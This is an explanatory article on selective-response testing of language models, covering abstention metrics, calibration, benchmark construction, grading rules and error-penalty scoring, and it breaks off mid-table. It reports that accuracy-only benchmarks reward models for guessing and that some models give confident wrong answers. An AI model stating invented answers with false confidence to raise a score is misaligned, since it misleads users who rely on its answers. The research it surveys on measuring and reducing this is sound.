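# Selective-response testing: do language models know which questions to decline?

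## What a selective-response test measures

A selective-response test is an exam in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may decline questions or must state how sure it is of each answer. Researchers score both which questions the model answers and what it answers. An ordinary exam counts only right answers, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as an answer the model knew.

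Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If allowed to leave questions blank, the first would skip most of the 40 it gets wrong, while the second would be just as likely to skip a question it gets right. A doctor could use the first model far more safely despite the identical scores, because its blanks show where someone has to check.

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. It points out that abstention comes in degrees, since a model may write that it cannot answer and then guess anyway. A test needs a rule for such replies. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they should decline, uses a second language model to classify each reply. A reply counts as an abstention if it says the model does not know or has serious doubts, or if it objects to the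 question itself. A direct answer without enough caveats does not count.

Researchers give a model the same questions with and without the option to decline. The results without that option, called the forced-answer baseline, show how the model would have answered the questions it declined, so researchers can judge whether it declined the right ones. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers when it can decline. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Neither figure means much alone. For example, a model that answers only one easy question in a hundred, and gets it right, has a selective accuracy of 100%.

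Statisticians express the same ideas with two functions. In the notation of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), f(x) is the system's answer to question x, and a selector g(x) equals 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is P(g(x) = 1). Selective risk is the expected loss on answered questions, E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], where y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. The selector is usually a cut-off on a confidence score, which the model states in words or researchers compute from its output.

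A model's confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches success rate. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### A ten-question example

Three imaginary models give the same answers to ten general-knowledge questions, six right and four wrong, and differ only in how confident they are in each answer.

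| Question | Answer given | Correct? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical symbol for gold | Au | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Author of *Pride and Prejudice* | Jane Austen | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell | 1989 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Largest planet in the solar system | Jupiter | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | No | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
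| First emperor of Rome | Augustus | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Bones in the adult human body | 206 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Composer of the "Unfinished Symphony" | Beethoven | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | Almaty | No | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Nobel Prize in Literature, 1948 | Hermann Hesse | No | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

The forced-answer baseline is 60% for all three.

Suppose each model now abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, model A drops only Almaty and Hesse, both wrong. It answers eight questions and gets six right, for a coverage of 80% and a selective accuracy of 75%. At 0.8, it also drops Beethoven, which is wrong, and Augustus and the 206 bones, which are right. It then answers five questions and gets four right, so coverage falls to 50% and selective accuracy rises only to 80%. The remaining error is Sydney, which neither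 threshold removes because model A's confidence in it is as high as its confidence in Jupiter.

Model B answers every question at the lower threshold and none at the higher one, where its selective accuracy is undefined. Model C answers every question at both thresholds.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. Model A's five answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10. Its three answers at 0.6 are right 67% of the time, a gap of about 0.07, and its two answers at 0.2 are both wrong, a gap of 0.20. Its ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.11. Model B's confidence is 60% and it is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model C has no gap on its six right answers and a gap of 0.99 on its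 four wrong ones, so its ECE is about 0.40.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The easiest way to compute it is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and average the pairs' scores. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 otherwise. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For model A, each of the four right answers at 0.9 ties with Sydney and ranks above the other three errors, which gives 14 points in all. Augustus and the 206 bones each rank below Sydney, tie with Beethoven and rank above the two errors at 0.2, which adds 5 points in all. The AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Model B's AUROC is 0.5, which is chance, because every pair ties, and model C's is 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair.

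The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. A model whose confidence always equals its average accuracy, as model B's does, scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Miscalibration adds to this figure, and sorting right answers from wrong ones subtracts from it. Model A's score is 0.24 + 0.014 − 0.093 = 0.161, and model C's is 0.24 + 0.392 − 0.24 = 0.392.

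| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy (coverage), threshold 0.5 | 75% (80%) | 60% (100%) | 60% (100%) |
| Selective accuracy (coverage), threshold 0.8 | 80% (50%) | none (0%) | 60% (100%) |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

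ECE ranks model B first, AUROC ranks model C first, and the Brier score ranks model A first. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't identify any of its errors. Model C's scores identify every error, even though they are close to certainty for all of those errors. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses model C to show that a model can have one of these properties without the other.

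Poor discrimination hurts abstention more than poor calibration does. Someone who noticed the pattern in model C's confidence could set the threshold at 0.995 and get six answers, all correct, but no threshold helps model B. Calibration matters when the threshold is fixed in advance, as when a model is told to answer only if it is at least 80% sure, or when a user takes the stated confidence literally.

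Servajean and Servajean object that AUROC depends on how good a model is at the underlying task, so a difference between two models may reflect only their ability at the task, not their self-assessment. They prefer meta-d′, a measure from psychology that compares the information in the confidence ratings with the information the task performance implies was available. AUROC is also unreliable on small samples. If model A had given Sydney a confidence of 0.2, its AUROC would have risen from 0.79 to 0.96, so a real test needs far more than ten questions.

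### Where the tests come from

People took exams of this kind long before language models did. For decades the SAT, the American college admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question and nothing for a blank. A blind guesser would gain a point one time in five and lose a quarter of a point the other four times, for an average of zero.

Engineers met the same problem in pattern recognition, where a machine has to assign an input, such as a printed character, to one of several classes. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between the rates of error and rejection. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits the rule to a 1957 paper by Chow. In its version, rejecting a case carries a fixed penalty, and the policy that minimizes the expected penalty is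 to name the most likely class when its probability exceeds a threshold and to reject the case otherwise. The proof assumes that the system knows the true probabilities, but a language model has only estimates, and how good they are is an open question. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Chow to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, who recast it in 2010 as a trade-off between risk and coverage, and then to language models.

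The closest precursor to these tests is an experiment from the psychology of memory. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. In the first round, the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the probability that each answer was right. In the second, they could leave questions blank. Some earned one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while others lost ten for each wrong answer.

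Students who had to produce their own answers, without a list of options, got about 47% right in the forced round. When they could withhold answers, 76% of those they gave were right under the mild penalty (50% coverage) and 88% under the harsh one (43% coverage). Accuracy rose because they left out answers they distrusted. Their recall had not improved, since only about 1% of answers changed between rounds. Across all groups, mean confidence was 0.89 for the answers students kept and 0.29 for those they withheld.

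In a second experiment, with 30 students, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed in "deceptive" questions, which readily bring a wrong answer to mind. Two of the errors in the table above, Sydney and Beethoven, come from their examples. On these questions the students averaged 12% right when forced to answer and only 21% when free to abstain. The researchers then put together a comparison set of ordinary and very hard questions with almost the same forced score, 11%, and there the freedom to abstain raised accuracy to 63%. The students knew about equally little in both cases, but on the comparison set they could tell which answers to trust.

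Koriat and Goldsmith therefore distinguished retention (what a person can retrieve), monitoring (how well the person judges it) and control (how the person acts on that judgement). The students they tested had little trouble with control. A single confidence cut-off for each student reproduced 92% of the decisions to answer or withhold in the first experiment, and the students followed their confidence even on deceptive questions, where it was nearly useless. A language model may not work this way. It might detect that an answer is unreliable and still give it, so low selective accuracy alone doesn't show whether monitoring or control has failed.

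Animals cannot say "I don't know", so psychologists gave them another way to decline. In the design described in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, the animal chooses between a memory test with a large reward for success and a small reward that is certain. Robert Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, used a version of this with rhesus macaques, which had to recognise an image after a delay and could sometimes opt out for a less preferred food. The macaques declined tests at long delays, when their memory was worse, according to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study that gave such tests to an Arctic fox. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that the macaques were also right more often on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not decline, which again serve as the forced-answer baseline.

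Hampton (2009) reduces the test to checking whether the subject skipped questions it did not know. This check is most convincing when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, because an animal might otherwise learn to avoid long delays without consulting its memory. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, notes that monkeys also tended to decline when the experimenters had shown them no image to remember. It finds strong evidence that rhesus macaques can monitor some memories, though researchers still dispute the mechanism. Researchers have since adapted the design for language models. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe experiments modelled on the animal studies. These experiments test, without asking for a self-report, whether a model can use knowledge of its own state.

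### Three reasons to decline

A model may decline because it does not know the answer, because the question has no answer, or because answering might do harm. Wen and colleagues similarly distinguish between the query, the model's knowledge and human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, illustrate each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has no single answer, because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that does not exist. For safety reasons, a model might decline to give a tutorial on picking a front-door lock.

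Itai and colleagues classify the question about the invented novel as a limit of the model's knowledge. For scoring an exam, it belongs with the unanswerable questions, because no further reading would let a model name the author. The distinction changes what counts as success. When a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, researchers can make the model reply and see whether abstaining would have avoided an error. Every direct answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so the model should decline however capable it is.

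Selective-response tests measure whether a model declines questions that are unanswerable or beyond its knowledge. Testers have to separate out safety refusals before scoring. A model that refuses a virology question as dangerous may still know the answer, so counting that refusal as an abstention would lower the model's coverage without showing what it knows.

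## Choosing the questions and offering the option to decline

### Hard questions with one answer

A selective-response test needs some questions that the model gets right and some that it gets wrong. If the model got them all right or all wrong, it could do well by always answering or always declining, without judging individual questions. Each question also needs one answer that a marker can check, because otherwise an apparent error may be a fault in the question.

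Many researchers use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The question writers had to specify what kind of answer they wanted, for example by asking in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, rather than where they met. Answers could not change over time. A second person answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. To keep the set hard, the writers tried each question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and dropped it unless at least one gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o, a later model in that family, got 38.2% of the questions right.

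That last filter excluded any question that all four models declined, because none of them had answered it wrongly. SimpleQA therefore favours questions that lead GPT-4 into an error, somewhat like the "deceptive" questions of Koriat and Goldsmith. The questions are hard for other models too, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 28.9% right, but that doesn't remove the bias.

Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty. Some questions are ambiguous, for example, and reputable sources disagree about the answers to others. These faults hardly matter for a model that gets 60 in 100 wrong, but they could account for more than half of the apparent errors of a model that gets 5 in 100 wrong. Some of that model's "confident mistakes" would then be right answers.

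Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, also found repetition in the original SimpleQA questions, 119 of which asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that declines all of them has made one judgement about its knowledge of Colombia, but the test counts it as 119. Haas and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and resolving or discarding questions with conflicting sources, among other steps. They also found that models with search tools get almost everything right, so a test of what a model knows has to be run without those tools. Published questions can also leak into training data, so Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) keep 90% of the 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* private.

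### Multiple choice or short answers

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test. A language model wrote three wrong options for each question: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the right answer was Michio Sugeno and the wrong options were Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o got 63.7% right on a sample of 1,000 converted questions, compared with 38.2% on the full set with short answers.

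Guessing explains only part of the rise. If GPT-4o could answer 38.2% of the questions without options and picked at random on the rest, it would score about 54%. The other ten points or so probably come from recognising a name it could not have produced, or from ruling out implausible options. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested a range of models on both SimpleQA questions and hard science questions. The models averaged 48% with options and 22.8% without.

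Lucky guesses also distort the measurement of abstention. Suppose a model knows the answers to 38 of 100 multiple-choice questions, guesses the rest, and can tell exactly which answers are guesses. When allowed to decline, it skips the other 62. But about 15 of those guesses were right in the forced run, so the test counts them as needless abstentions, even though the model declined only the questions it didn't know. Short answers largely avoid this problem because a blind guess at a name or date almost never succeeds. Multiple choice is easier to mark because it takes no judgement, and it lets researchers read off the probability the model gives each option. Short answers are better unless researchers need those probabilities.

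### Getting a forced-answer baseline

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly and left 35.0% unanswered. Had it answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 28.9% to 63.9%, and the published figures do not show where in that range it would fall. Rerunning the same questions without the option to decline would give its actual score.

Leaving out the option to decline doesn't ensure that a model answers every question, because some models decline anyway. Ackerman's analysis excluded the questions that models declined in the baseline run. This is reasonable, but it removes some of the clearest cases of model uncertainty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, instead told models never to abstain in the baseline.

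The baseline should come from a separate conversation from the one that offers the option to decline. If a model has just written "I don't know", it may guess carelessly when asked to answer, which would make its decision to decline look better justified than it was. If it answers first, it is then deciding whether to stand by that answer rather than whether it knows the answer. Seeing the option to decline may also change the model's answer or its confidence, so Kumaran and colleagues collected both in a run that didn't mention declining.

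The drawback of separate runs is that some answers change between them. When Kumaran and colleagues added the opt-out, GPT-4o ranked its original choice above the other real options on only 82% of questions. The models Ackerman tested changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. The baseline answer is therefore not always the one the model would have given or withheld in the second run.

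Moon's result depends on how changed answers are handled. Moon compared the models' own abstentions with a rule that declined the same number of questions, picking those where the model gave its own answer the lowest probability of being correct. The share of declined questions that the model had answered correctly was 6.8 percentage points higher for the models than for the rule. Two other ways of handling changed answers gave gaps of 1.3 and 14.8 points. A result that varies this much needs at least a check on the questions where the answer stayed the same.

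### Ways to decline

The simplest way to let a model decline is to add an opt-out to the answer choices. The reply then needs no interpretation, because the model picks an option. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, added an opt-out to medical exam questions. They also removed essential information from the questions and tested those versions with and without the opt-out. But a model's choice also depends on the order of the options. Kumaran and colleagues found that shuffling them changed GPT-4o's accuracy and confidence, so a model might choose an opt-out more or less often if it always comes last.

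Letting the model write "I don't know" is closer to how people use chatbots. Jackson and colleagues, for instance, tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. With this option, whether the model declines also depends on how its developer trained it to talk about doubt and how literally it follows instructions. In Moon's tests, adding one line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%.

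Ackerman let models hand questions to a teammate instead. The model first sees the teammate's record on earlier questions, and its goal is to maximise the team's number of right answers. It should hand over a question whenever its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's. To do this, it must estimate the teammate's skill and act on that estimate, but some models rarely deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record.

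Adding a teammate complicates the test, but it seems to make models less likely to skip questions just because they look obscure. Ackerman also tried a plain "pass" option, with a point for each right answer and a point off for each wrong one. With this option, models' decisions to pass followed their estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer more closely than they did with the teammate. A model can use such an estimate to skip questions without consulting its own knowledge. Ackerman found that the teammate does not remove this habit.

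In the last design, the model can withdraw an answer it has already given. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions with no mention of declining, then showed them their answers. The models could pass each answer on to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". This prevents drift, since the model judges the same answer that the researcher marks. However, withdrawing an answer is a different task from noticing before answering that one doesn't know, and a model may be inclined to defend an answer presented as its own. The wording matters here too, since the models withdrew fewer answers when Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the prompt.

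In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested models without inviting them to decline. They started the model's reply with a wrong answer it had given earlier, such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, and let it continue. They used only errors that the model contradicted when questioned separately, for example about where Clinton was born. Even so, the three small models retracted at most about a quarter of their errors, and in one case under 2%. A model that fails to correct itself unprompted may still have the knowledge to do so.

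### Doubting oneself and doubting the exam

Kumaran and colleagues introduced their extra choice with the warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one. This warning prompts the model to check the options, whereas "decline if you are unsure" prompts it to assess its own knowledge, and the two instructions can lead to different decisions. A model with no information about the Rosenblatt Award should have low confidence in its answer, but it has no particular reason to conclude that the winner's name is missing. The name might instead appear to be missing to a model that can identify the winner, which could lead it to decline. In the example that Kumaran and colleagues print, the correct option reads "Michael Sugeno" instead of "Michio", so a careful reader could conclude that none of the four options is correct.

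When the prompt warns that some questions may have no right answer listed, a model may abstain because it doubts its own knowledge or because it suspects the right answer is missing. Researchers who want to measure only self-doubt should tell the model that every question has a right answer on the list. Those who want to study how models handle missing answers need questions where the warning is true. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a test that gives the model two versions of each question, both with the same abstain option. One version includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with another wrong answer. Declining the first version is a false abstention, and picking an answer in the second is a false commitment. A model that tends to abstain whatever the question will do badly on the first version and well on the second.

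### Marking the replies

Wei and colleagues use a language model to grade free-text replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grade depends on the answer a reply commits to, not its tone, so a hesitant answer is still marked correct or incorrect. Haas and colleagues keep the three grades but change the grading instructions. Both sets of instructions use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha.

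| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, but not sure | Correct | Correct |
| Two children; one is Malia, not sure about the other | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Malia | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Possibly James, but please check | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect | Not attempted |

The last row matters when wrong answers lose points, because a model that lists several guesses without choosing one is penalized under the old instructions but not under the new ones. Haas and colleagues also added an explicit range of accepted values for numerical answers. For a question whose answer is 8,282, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct.

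Other researchers classify replies differently. The instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) treat expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, so the reply in the first row could count as declining. The instructions in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) count an answer with a disclaimer as an answer. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, marks a refusal as incorrect if the model invents an excuse for it, such as a lack of clear records. This penalizes a false statement, but it also counts a declined question as an error. Jackson and colleagues give partial answers a separate grade, while the shortened instructions in *Cortex* (2026) count incomplete answers as incorrect and vague ones as not attempted. Coverage figures from tests with different rules are not comparable, even if the questions are the same.

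Graders can also disagree under a single rule. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two. To find replies that were graded inconsistently, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times with a lot of randomness. The grades varied most on approximate numbers, right answers with extra material, soft refusals and claims that the information does not exist. The last two concern whether the model answered at all, so a high overall agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement on the replies that matter most here.

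Moon compared three graders with blind labels on 240 replies. Two language models agreed with the labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of them. A fixed rule, which checked answers against a list and looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence, agreed on 83.8%. Across Moon's main tests, well over a third of the abstentions that the primary grader found did not appear in the first sentence. The fixed rule found almost no abstentions for three of the four model families, and two of the study's conclusions changed when Moon used it. Ackerman used a panel of three language models from companies other than the tested model's own, and excluded answers on which they disagreed. Using other companies' models guards against favouritism, but excluding disagreements probably discards more hedged replies than plain ones.

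### A checklist for published tests

- **Questions:** Does each have one checkable answer, and how many are faulty? Which models did the researchers use to select hard ones?
- **Guessing:** How often would a blind guess be right?
- **Baseline:** Did the model have to answer the same questions in a separate conversation? What happened to any it still declined?
- **Drift:** How often did answers change between runs, and does the result hold where they didn't?
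- **Opt-out:** What was the exact wording? Did it urge caution or hint at trick questions, and did the researchers try another version?
- **Marking:** How did they treat hedged, partial and multiple answers? Did people check those replies, and does a second grader give the same result?
- **Results:** Do they include coverage alongside selective accuracy, and show which questions the model declined?

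## Scoring right answers, errors and abstentions

Once a grader has sorted a model's replies into right answers, errors and abstentions, researchers must decide how to score each. In a simple scheme, a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses L points. The penalty L determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

### When answering pays

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If the model gives that answer, it gains one point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better on average when

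p − L(1 − p) > 0.

Multiplying out the bracket gives p(1 + L) > L, and dividing by 1 + L gives

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The table gives t for four penalties and the average score for answering at three levels of p.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Answering at p = 0.6 | Answering at p = 0.8 | Answering at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
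| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, which gives a threshold of 0.2, the chance that a blind guess among five options is right. In Koriat and Goldsmith's harsher condition, participants lost ten shekels for each error, which gives a threshold of about 0.91.

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, one for a right answer and none for an error. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so answering is better when p > t. The two schemes rank models in the same order because subtracting t from every mark and dividing by 1 − t turns the marks 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,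 prefer giving credit for abstentions because the incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

If a model gets a share r of the questions right and a share w wrong, its average score is r − Lw. This is positive only if its selective accuracy, r/(r + w), is above the threshold t. A model with a negative score would have done better by declining every question.

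Like Chow's rule, this assumes that the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Suppose the three imaginary models from the ten-question example follow the rule, using their confidence as p. At L = 1, model A declines its two least certain answers and scores 6 − 2 = 4, while models B and C answer everything and score 6 − 4 = 2. At L = 3, model A answers five questions and scores 4 − 3 = 1. Model B declines everything and scores zero. Model C still answers everything, because it is at least 99% confident each time, and scores 6 − 12 = −6.

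### Why plain accuracy favours guessing

Plain accuracy is the case L = 0. The threshold is then zero, so any answer with some chance of being right beats an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, because whatever the test-taker believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced an earlier version of the work, uses birthdays as an example. A model that guesses a date at random will be right about once in 365 tries, whereas "I don't know" never scores.

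The proof is about scores, which affect models only if developers act on them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do, by choosing training data, model designs and algorithms partly on benchmark results. Developers would then tend to choose a version of a model that guesses over one that abstains. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of today's guessing it explains.

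Better-informed models would need to guess less often, but Kalai and colleagues expect some gaps in knowledge to remain, because some questions have no available answer and others concern facts a model could hardly have learned. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. If a pretrained model produced only valid statements, anyone could use it to sort valid statements from invalid ones by checking which ones it assigns a high probability. Producing valid statements is therefore at least as hard as sorting them, and no pattern helps to sort statements about an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday.

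In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated and covers only pretraining. Developers can later train the model to abstain, but abstaining lowers its score under plain accuracy.

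### Two models with similar accuracy

Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA. OpenAI had published its own figures for both in the GPT-5 system card, the technical document that accompanied the model. The table gives both sets of results, with scores in points per 100 questions.

| Model and source | Right | Wrong | Declined | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
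|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (Kalai and colleagues) | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini (Kalai and colleagues) | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in both runs, but it makes about three times as many errors. In the figures from Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty per error is above about 0.08 points. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate differs by 11 percentage points between the two runs, but the ranking is the same.

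GPT-5-mini still scores below zero at L = 1. In the run by Kalai and colleagues, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered, and it needed more than 50% to score above zero.

Kalai and colleagues also ran both models with an instruction to make their best guess, which works as a forced-answer baseline. GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. It had therefore missed few right answers by abstaining, and its lower accuracy in the first run was due to caution rather than to knowing less.

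Some tests combine accuracy and selective accuracy instead of choosing a penalty. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. If a model answers a of N questions and gets c right, its F-score is 2c/(N + a). GPT-5-mini gets 0.23 and o4-mini 0.21, so the F-score also puts the more cautious model first. But answering one more question raises the F-score if the chance of being right is above c/(N + a), which is half the model's current F-score. For GPT-5-mini, that threshold is 12%. It is even lower for a weaker model, whereas a fixed penalty sets the same threshold for every model.

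### How common benchmarks treat abstention

Wei and colleagues intended SimpleQA to favour a model that answers as many questions as it can but declines those it isn't confident about. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often the headline figure anyway. To see how widespread the problem is, they examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards they consulted in mid-2025.

Nine of the ten benchmarks grade replies as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice exams, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, a model scores zero whether it submits a faulty fix or says it could not find one. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grader is instructed to give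 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which Kalai and colleagues argue can't replace a count of false answers. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error, even though it never gives a false answer.

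Ten benchmarks chosen for their influence can't show what share of all tests favours guessing. HELM, the large collection behind one of the leaderboards, also contains tests in which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct option. The leading rankings have also changed since 2025. Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, now has a test that penalises errors among its nine tests.

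### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding error penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the scoring rule in each question. They call this an open rubric, as opposed to a closed rubric, where the model is given only the question. With an open rubric, the model might be told that an error costs one point, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If the benchmark measures ordinary accuracy, the model would be told that only right answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess.

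Some exams for people also penalize errors, or used to, and explain the grading in their instructions. *Why language models hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the paper, cites India's engineering and medical entrance exams and the American Mathematics Competitions as examples. The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.

The argument for stating the error penalty in the prompt is that no single penalty suits every use. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented load limit for a lift could kill someone. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do well when it is harsh and a bold model when it is mild, so neither will be best overall, and developers could keep arguing about which penalty is right. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can in principle be best at every level, by guessing when errors carry no penalty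 and abstaining when the penalty is high. Developers would no longer have to give up accuracy to get a model that can also abstain.

The preprint also explains why its proposal targets existing benchmarks. Researchers have already built tests that penalize false answers, but a developer gains little from doing well on one if abstaining lowers the model's score on most other benchmarks.

### An experiment with four models

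To test open rubrics, Kalai and colleagues ran the full SimpleQA set on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The closed-rubric prompt contained only the question, while the open-rubric prompts also stated the credit for abstaining, in versions equivalent to L = 0, 1, 3 and 9.

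They also tested a consistency check meant to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first; otherwise it returns "I don't know". For the open rubric at L = 0, where abstaining is pointless, the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

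| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
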